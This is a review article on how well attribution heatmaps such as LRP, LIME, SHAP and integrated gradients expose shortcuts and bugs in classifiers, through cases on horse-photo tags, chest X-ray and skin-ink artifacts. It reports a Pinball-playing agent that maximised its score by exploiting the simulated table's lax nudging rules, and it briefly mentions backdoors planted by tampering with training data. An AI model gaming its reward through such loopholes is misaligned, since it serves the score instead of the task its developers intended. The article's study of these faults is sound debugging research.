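# How Well Attribution Methods Detect Spurious Correlations and Model Bugs

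## Attribution methods, shortcuts and what it means to detect a bug

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine learning model a score for its contribution to one prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record. For images, software usually draws the scores as colours over the picture, producing a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Much of the appeal of these methods is for debugging. A developer who can see which pixels drove a prediction might notice that the model is right for the wrong reason and fix it before anyone relies on it.

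The evidence conflicts on how often developers notice a model's faults from explanations. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) contrast several well-known demonstrations, in which an explanation exposed a faulty classifier, with a series of studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find such faults using the same kind of tool. How often these tools succeed depends largely on what counts as detecting a fault.

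### Clever Hans and the shortcut

The usual example of being right for the wrong reason is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that in controlled tests Hans got 98% of the answers right when the questioner knew the number on a card, but 8% when nobody present could see the card. Large blinders had a similar effect. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was watching for a tiny, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head, which came when the taps reached the expected number. Pfungst could produce a wrong answer by controlling this cue. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

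Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to software in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that scores well on its test set by using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores, so finding one in the data does not show that the model uses it.

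In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used a small example to show how testing can miss a shortcut. They trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify the images by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules also work on new images from the same source, so a high test score doesn't show which rule the network learned. This network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the label.

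Test accuracy can hide a shortcut because developers usually collect one pool of data and split it at random, so whatever accompanies the label in the training set also accompanies it in the test set. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either belief but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting more data does not solve the problem, because large datasets also have systematic biases.

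Test data that differ systematically from the training data can expose a shortcut, but someone has to obtain such data or know which property to vary. Attribution methods seem to avoid this problem because they work on the data already at hand.

### What the methods compute

The simplest attribution method is the gradient map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) defines it as the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel, or how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. This definition works poorly where a model's response has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the only input gets no credit for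 the change.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ (an uninformative reference input, such as a black image) and adds up the gradients along a straight line from there to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline, a property called completeness.

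*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that record where in the image various patterns occur. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks described in the paper, so a small tag can share a cell with whatever lies next to it.

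*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at every layer, until each input has a share and the shares sum to the output.

LIME and SHAP don't need access to the model's internals. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of an input with parts switched off (words deleted, patches of the image greyed out) and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages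 how much the model's expected output changes when each feature is revealed. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, so in practice software approximates it.

A heatmap can look convincing and still carry very little information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely did. Integrated gradients fell in between, with the outline of a bird still visible after several layers had been randomized, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals. A method that gives much the same map for a trained network and a randomized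 one cannot help anyone find a fault in the weights.

It is less clear how much to conclude from a failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects but only one determines the label. Researchers still apply the check to new methods, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing is best treated as a minimum requirement, because a map that responds to the weights may still highlight the wrong cue.

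### Where bugs come from

A shortcut is only one way a model can go wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) define a bug as contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. They classify bugs by where the defect occurs.

- Faults in the training data include spurious correlations, such as a collection in which every bird appears against blue sky, and wrong labels.
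- Faults in the model's parameters arise, for example, when an error in the code accidentally resets some of the trained weights.
- Faults in the test inputs occur when the model receives data unlike its training data, or when someone prepares the images differently at prediction time.

Target leakage and backdoors also count as training-data defects, though the 2020 paper did not test them. Target leakage means training on information that encodes the answer or would not be available when the prediction is needed. A backdoor is a fault that someone adds deliberately so that a chosen pattern causes a chosen output. An attacker can add one by tampering with the training examples.

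We have no reason to expect one tool to work equally well for all of these. A heatmap can point to a tag in the corner of a photograph because the tag has a location. But if someone has labelled a dog "bird", a heatmap that highlights the dog doesn't show that the label is wrong. The experiments in the 2020 paper roughly fit this pattern, as the maps reflected a planted background but hardly differed between correctly labelled and mislabelled examples.

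### A worked example: the tagged horse

Suppose a model computes its "horse" score as h + 3t, where h measures the visible evidence of a horse and t is 1 if the photograph carries a copyright tag and 0 otherwise. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a real image classifier that relied on a source tag present in about a fifth of the horse pictures. For a linear model like this one, the natural attribution for each input is its weight times its value. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug a prediction. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same numbers.

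| Photograph | h | t | Score | Credit to horse | Credit to tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| Untagged horse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| Tagged car | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 (100%) |

On the tagged horse, the tag receives 75% of the attribution, so anyone who looks at the map has a fair chance of spotting the problem. On the untagged horse, the animal receives all the attribution and the map looks normal, although the model has the same fault. The last row shows how serious the fault is. A car with a tag scores higher than a horse without one, so no cut-off on the score can accept the horse and reject the car.

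The attribution map of the untagged horse correctly explains a prediction in which the tag played no part. But it explains only that prediction, so it doesn't show that the whole model is sound.

Some methods do reflect the missing tag, at least in a case this simple. The plain gradient is 1 for the horse and 3 for the tag on every photograph, tagged or not. SHAP, for a linear model with independent features, gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If one photograph in ten carries a tag, the tag scores 2.7 on a tagged horse and −0.3 on an untagged one, a small negative score for the tag's absence. Neither result helps much with real images, where the tag is a pattern spread over many pixels and a deep network's gradient at an empty corner may be zero for the same reason as in the flat function above. LIME can only remove what the photograph contains,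 and greying out an empty corner never produces a tag.

### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

The easiest task is to confirm a known signal, which is a shortcut that somebody already suspects or has been told about. The method in the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues is to compute the attribution on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue accompanies. This works well with the tagged horse. But a person who knows what to look for can also use a more direct method, the edit test, which means adding, removing or changing the cue and measuring how the prediction changes. Cutting out the tag lowers the horse's score from 4 to 1, and pasting it onto a car raises the car's score from 0 to 3. Pfungst's fourteen taps were also an edit test. So attribution is most likely to work on the task where people need it least, because they can use the edit test instead.

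Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects, an unknown signal, is harder, and people who recommend heatmaps usually have this task in mind. Compare the faulty model, h + 3t, with a sound one whose score is simply h. On untagged photographs, weight times value gives identical attributions for both models, so a reviewer must open a tagged picture to see any difference. Ten randomly chosen horse pictures will include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time if one in five has a tag, but only about 10% of the time if one in a hundred does. Even then, the reviewer must recognise that the highlighted patch is out of place, and a cue such as a blurred background may not produce a distinct patch.

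An attribution method must also avoid false alarms, where it highlights a cue that the model does not use. In principle, integrated gradients avoid them by assigning exactly zero to any input that the model's output does not depend on. But a trained network's output usually depends at least slightly on any group of pixels, and methods that multiply the gradient by the input tend to reproduce the input's outlines. In the 2018 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, such outlines persisted even in maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. A crisp, bright tag could therefore stand out in the map of a model that barely uses it. A success rate for confirming shortcuts means little on its own, because a method that highlighted every tag would flag the tag as a shortcut whether or not the model used it.

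An organisation ultimately has to decide correctly whether to release the model, retrain it or collect better data, and an accurate attribution map does not guarantee that it will. People have to look at the map, understand it and give it weight even when the model's accuracy is good. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants relied mainly on the predicted labels instead. People also need knowledge that no attribution method supplies. A heatmap can show that a model used a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, but someone who knows the subject has to judge that the tag has no bearing on the patient's bone age.

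Measuring performance on any of these tasks requires knowing what the model really uses, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical evaluation they could think of had this problem, because when a map looked odd, they could not tell whether the model or the attribution method was at fault. The planted-signal test avoids this problem by using a known shortcut. Researchers put the shortcut into the training data, confirm by an edit test that the model uses it, and only then check whether the explanation shows it. Reports from the field have no known shortcut to check against and usually begin with a map that someone found strange. They are good evidence that discovery is possible but poor evidence of how often it fails, because shortcuts that nobody noticed go unreported.

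## Case reports: shortcuts found by looking at single heatmaps

A heatmap led researchers to a real fault in a public dataset, the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Much of the argument for debugging with attribution methods rests on a handful of cases like this one. The strength of each case as evidence depends on who noticed the fault, whether an edit test confirmed it, and whether it arose naturally or someone planted it.

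### The horse tag

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used LRP to compare two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs for recognising 20 kinds of object. (Bach later published as Lapuschkin.) One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that measures edge patterns in many small patches, summarises their statistics and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It also summarises parts of the picture separately, including each quadrant, so it can learn that something in the bottom left corner goes with a label. The other was a neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

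Across all 20 classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72%, against 60% for the Fisher vector model. (Average precision is high when a model ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't.) On horses, the scores were much closer, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. Bach and colleagues asked whether similar scores meant that the models had learned equally good features, and the heatmaps suggested that they had not. In one horse picture, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider. Almost all of the Fisher vector model's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed a small copyright tag. The model's average heatmap over a sample of horse pictures also showed high relevance in that corner, so the pattern was not limited to the first picture.

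Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported similar tags in about 20% of the benchmark's horse pictures. When they cut the tag out of one photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output was almost unchanged. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the model's prediction changed from car to horse.

This is about as strong as evidence from a case report can be. Nobody planted the tag, and according to the researchers it had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The edits show that the model responded to the tag itself, not to something that accompanied it, but they don't measure how many of its correct answers depended on the tag. About four in five horse pictures have no tag, so the tag cannot explain most of the model's success. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the heatmaps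 highlighted hurdles.

It is harder to decide whether a hurdle is a shortcut, and a heatmap can't show this. The same model recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Unlike a copyright tag in a horse photo, water has a meaningful connection to the object, but a model that needs water to recognise boats will still fail on one in a dry dock.

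The comparison also doesn't show that neural networks resist such shortcuts. This network had already learned about animals from ImageNet and was then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2012, whereas the Fisher vector model was trained on the 2007 edition. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later experimented on the 2007 pictures, when the watermark shortcut was already well known, and reported high relevance, with high certainty, on both the watermark and a horse's rider.

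### The Pinball agent

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball from the screen image and scored better than human players. Late in training, its LRP maps showed relevance on a few high-scoring parts of the table and none on the flippers. When the researchers watched the play that had produced these maps, they saw that the agent was steering the ball only by nudging the table. It sent the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to the other side, where it could score indefinitely. It never nudged hard enough to trigger the game's tilt penalty, but the researchers note that on a physical table a few strong movements would have ended the turn.

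This fault, if it is one, also arose naturally. The agent's task was to maximise the score, and nudging does that. The weakness is in the simulated table, which allows more nudging than a real one, so the agent exploited a loophole in the game rather than a spurious correlation in the data.

The researchers confirmed their reading by watching the game, not by editing the screen to test it. That is enough for the main claim, because a record of the agent's moves would show whether it uses the flippers. They argue that the heatmap revealed this behavior in a single game, while an observer without one would have to watch many more. Some of their other inferences need stronger evidence. The heatmaps also highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen, which change each time the ball passes through the pipe, and the researchers concluded that the agent used them to track its progress. They could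 have tested this by erasing the icons and checking whether the agent still moved on after the fourth pass.

Such tests were rare in this literature. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. Atrey and colleagues then ran their own edit tests by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and several researchers (including Lapuschkin and colleagues) had concluded that agents deliberately make and use such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap.

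Their results for a second game, Amidar, are more mixed. The maps highlighted the displayed score, which a player doesn't need to look at. Altering the displayed score made the agent play worse, so the maps had highlighted something the agent used. But the maps looked much the same however the researchers altered the score, even though some alterations hurt the agent's play far more than others. These experiments used other attribution methods and a differently trained agent, so they don't overturn the Pinball case, but they do suggest treating a heatmap as a source of hypotheses, as Atrey and colleagues recommend.

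### The husky and the wolf

The other famous case is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built it to be bad, though people often cite it as a discovery. They hand-picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of an existing image network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" when there wasn't, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention this classifier alongside their horse tag as another example of a model learning an artifact, but they don't say that the fault was deliberate.

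Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could detect the problem, using 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

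| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the explanations probably caused much of it. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. Twelve had already thought of it from the predictions alone, although all of them had other guesses too. The task was also easier than most real debugging, because both errors fitted the snow rule, snow is easy to see and name, and the students had only ten pictures. The experiment should be grouped with planted-signal tests, because it shows that informed people can identify a simple shortcut from an explanation, but not that anyone has found such a fault in a model that wasn't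 deliberately given one.

### Shortcuts in foundation models

Unlike the horse classifier, which did one job, a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers build on, so a shortcut inside it can reach many products. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in several image foundation models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

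These models don't assign labels. They turn each picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x), called a representation, and similar pictures should get similar lists. Ordinary LRP explains one output for one picture, so the researchers used an extension called BiLRP, which explains why a model treats two pictures as alike. The similarity score is the sum of the products Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′) over all positions k in the two lists. BiLRP divides that score among pairs of features, one from each picture:

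BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

It runs LRP on each number in both lists, multiplies the scores for every pair of pixels, and adds up the results. In practice, the software groups the pixels into patches and draws lines between the patches that contribute most to the similarity.

The first model was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues used its representations to train a classifier for COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. When they compared pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, BiLRP traced the similarity to written annotations that appeared on both images. The classifier's errors fit this finding. The X-rays came from two collections, and all the positive cases came from the same one. The classifier wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 test images without COVID-19 (40%) from that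 collection and none from the other.

The X-ray case is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers merged the two collections themselves to imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic. The error rates also compare groups of images that may differ in more than their annotations. Anyone who knew where the images came from could have calculated those rates without a heatmap, though the researchers point out that BiLRP has the advantage of not needing that information.

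The researchers had better evidence for the original CLIP. When CLIP compared two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP highlighted a text logo in the lower left corner of both. The researchers then added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that it no longer helped tell them apart. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A classifier built on SimCLR, another foundation model, lost 0.3 points, and one built on BarlowTwins lost none. BiLRP had shown both of these models relying on the truck itself. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text nearly eliminated the loss, leaving accuracy at 85.2% without the added logos and 85.0% with them. These results convincingly confirm the shortcut but are not quite a discovery, because the researchers acknowledge that earlier work had already found models using logos to recognise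 garbage trucks.

On pictures of fish, the maps for all three models highlighted people instead of the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested the models only on pictures that contained people, with the classes rebalanced. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for BarlowTwins, 3.6 for SimCLR and 2.7 for CLIP. An ordinary supervised network lost 2.0 points on the same pictures, so part of the drop may be because these pictures are harder to classify.

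The team also studied models that inspect factory products for defects. One of them compares each new picture with the most similar pictures of defect-free products. It appeared to work well, and its heatmaps lay mostly on the real defects, but some relevance fell on the background, and a further analysis traced this to pixel-level detail. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. An ordinary heatmap would have given little warning of this. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found such effects, at least in some cases, in every defect-detecting model it examined, although the team presents its work as the first to show them in unsupervised models.

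A case from November 2026 involves a much smaller model. In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) designed image classifiers for quantum and optical hardware, with heatmaps that add up exactly to the quantity they explain. In one classifier, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark border. In a typical leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence was in a two-pixel-wide ring around the edge, which covered 23% of the area. When the researchers blanked out that ring, accuracy on leopards dropped to 10%.

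Blanking the border was a less clean test than cutting out a copyright tag. Overall accuracy fell 15 points, from 62% to 47%, but leopards were only a tenth of the test pictures and could account for at most 9 of those points. The edit must have hurt other classes too, perhaps because it removed useful parts of the picture. The researchers got better evidence by trimming the photographs and retraining the model, after which the ring's share of the leopard evidence fell to 17%.

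### Why the successes give no detection rate

| Case | Who noticed | How they checked | Arose naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag | Developers of LRP | Cut the tag out, pasted it onto a car | Yes |
| Pinball agent | Developers of LRP | Watched the game | Yes |
| Husky and wolf | Nobody, since LIME's developers built the fault | Tried 60 more pictures | No |
| Text on X-rays | A team including developers of LRP | Compared error rates between collections | Partly, in a dataset the team had merged |
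| Truck logo | The same team, after earlier reports | Added a logo to every picture | Yes |
| Leopard border | Designers of the classifier and its maps | Blanked the border, then trimmed and retrained | Yes |

In every natural case, the people who noticed the fault had helped develop the attribution method or the heatmaps they used. They knew how to read the maps, had time to follow up anything odd, and had good reason to publish what they found, so ordinary developers may do worse at finding such faults.

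A list of successes can't show how often heatmaps work, even for experts. Suppose that N models have a shortcut, that looking at heatmaps exposes it in a fraction d of them, and that a fraction p of those discoveries are published. The number of published cases is then N × d × p. Ten published cases are equally consistent with 20 faulty models, a detection rate of 50% and publication of every discovery, and with 10,000 faulty models, a detection rate of 1% and publication of one discovery in ten. To tell these situations apart, we would have to count the faults that heatmaps missed, but nobody records faults that go unnoticed.

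Missed shortcuts are occasionally discovered later. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag but overlooked another artifact in the same project. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes without noticing that their neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model, used the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. They found this shortcut only when they sorted the heatmaps by computer. Other shortcuts are discovered only after publication. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes models that seemed to have learned how drug molecules bind to proteins. Later control calculations, together with explanation methods, showed that the models had largely memorised similar molecules.

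False alarms also go uncounted, because a developer who tests a strange bright patch and finds that the model doesn't use it has little reason to write a paper. Such patches may be common, since *Feature salience* (2026) found that a watermark stood out in heatmaps even for models whose training pictures had none. Without the cut-out and pasted-car tests, the bright corner in the horse heatmaps would have been much weaker evidence.

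The published record could also understate how useful heatmaps are, because a company that spots a tag in a heatmap, removes it from its data and retrains the model will usually have no reason to tell anyone.

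## Case reports: medical imaging classifiers

Many of the other cases that people cite in favor of heatmaps come from medical imaging. Routine care creates shortcuts that a classifier can learn, because hospitals X-ray their sickest patients on portable machines and doctors mark suspicious moles with ink. But researchers can also catch a faulty model without heatmaps, by testing it on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data (external validation) or by asking a radiologist to review its mistakes. So for each well-known case, it matters whether a heatmap exposed the artifact or only illustrated it afterwards.

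### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well pneumonia detectors work on X-rays from hospitals not in their training data. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH; 112,120), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (3,807). Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

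AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on pooled data from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Knowing only where each X-ray was taken is enough to get most of that high internal score. About 91% of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image puts them in the right order 73% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ran this rule on their test set.

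Scoring the two hospitals separately also exposes the problem. The pooled network's AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained at each hospital alone, so pooling barely changed its ability to recognise pneumonia at either one. In Indiana the pooled network scored 0.815, better than the other two, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. Much of its drop from 0.931 therefore reflects an inflated internal score. The Indiana figure is also uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

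To vary the shortcut directly, the researchers then drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed the difference in rates between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on both hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
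| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on pooled data but tended to do worse in Indiana. This experiment, which involved no heatmaps, comes close to a planted-signal test because the researchers controlled how useful the shortcut was. It is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

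### The metal token

The heatmaps in this study came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. People often misreport them as showing that the pneumonia detector relied on a metal token, the small marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. Zech and colleagues planned the heatmap analysis after the external tests, to find out how a network could identify an X-ray's source. The hospital network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

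They used activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 regions and applies the network's final classification step to each region alone. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even the image with the fewest had 21. (Each region of the grid also carries information from surrounding pixels, so this count probably overstates how many separate places give the hospital away.)

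The token stood out only after the researchers subtracted the scores for the other two hospitals and then the average over the whole image, which left only the regions with unusually strong evidence. They explained that they needed this step because so many regions contributed. A reader who sees only the final map could easily conclude that covering the token would solve the problem, but most of the image would still identify the hospital. Such diffuse signatures are generally hard to show in a heatmap.

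In the same study, a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they reviewed the images by hand, and they did not test whether the pneumonia detector used them.

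### COVID-19 detectors

Heatmaps played a larger part in the best-known study of COVID-19 detectors. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that recognised the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so a network could score well by detecting any difference between the sources instead of the disease.

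They trained networks in the same way, using 408 X-rays from figures in scientific publications and other online sources as positive examples and the NIH collection as negative examples. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did worse on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region. Simpler models did no better on new data. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the presence of infected patients with normal-looking lungs does not fully explain it.

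The team had good reason to suspect shortcuts, but the external test could not show which ones. To find out, they used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines (here, X-rays from patients without COVID-19) instead of using one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the online collection. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the strongest highlighting was in the bottom corners, outside the lungs, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

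The diaphragm is harder to interpret than a marker. Radiologists don't routinely use it to assess COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues thought its importance to the classifier reflected differences in how patients were standing or which way the X-ray beam passed through them. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the map alone whether the classifier was picking up those differences or some unfamiliar sign of disease.

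The researchers therefore added generated images as a second kind of evidence. They trained one generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and another to do the reverse. Each converted image also had to turn back into the original when it passed through the other network, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as real disease would produce, but also altered markers and altered brightness at the borders. These images show what changed at a border, whereas an ordinary heatmap can highlight the border without showing what about it matters.

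The generative networks learned what distinguishes the two image collections, which may not be what the COVID-19 detector uses. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this by running the detector on the converted images, and its predictions reliably changed. But the conversion altered the lungs, markers and borders together, so this test cannot separate their effects.

Manual edits showed that markers and shoulder position could affect the model's predictions. The team swapped the markers between an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from a patient without the disease. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another negative X-ray, the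 team moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

These edits confirm that the detector responds to both cues, but a few altered images cannot show how much of its accuracy depends on them. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detector's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That conclusion is less certain than the finding about markers, because they inferred it from the size of the performance drop on external data and from evidence that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals.

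DeGrave and colleagues make a good argument for using more than external validation, because shortcuts can carry over to new hospitals. They found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and familiar hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still pass an external test. They conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their study better supports Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to treat heatmaps as a source of hypotheses and then test them.

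Some shortcuts in these datasets can't be cut out of the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. They trained models specifically to detect such shortcuts.

### Ink and coloured patches on skin

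Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

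| Version of the picture | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

This edit test used real ink on skin, and it leaves little doubt that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores. Cropping is a less exact edit because it also removes surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the picture, which may be why the network did better on the cropped pictures than on the ones that never had ink.

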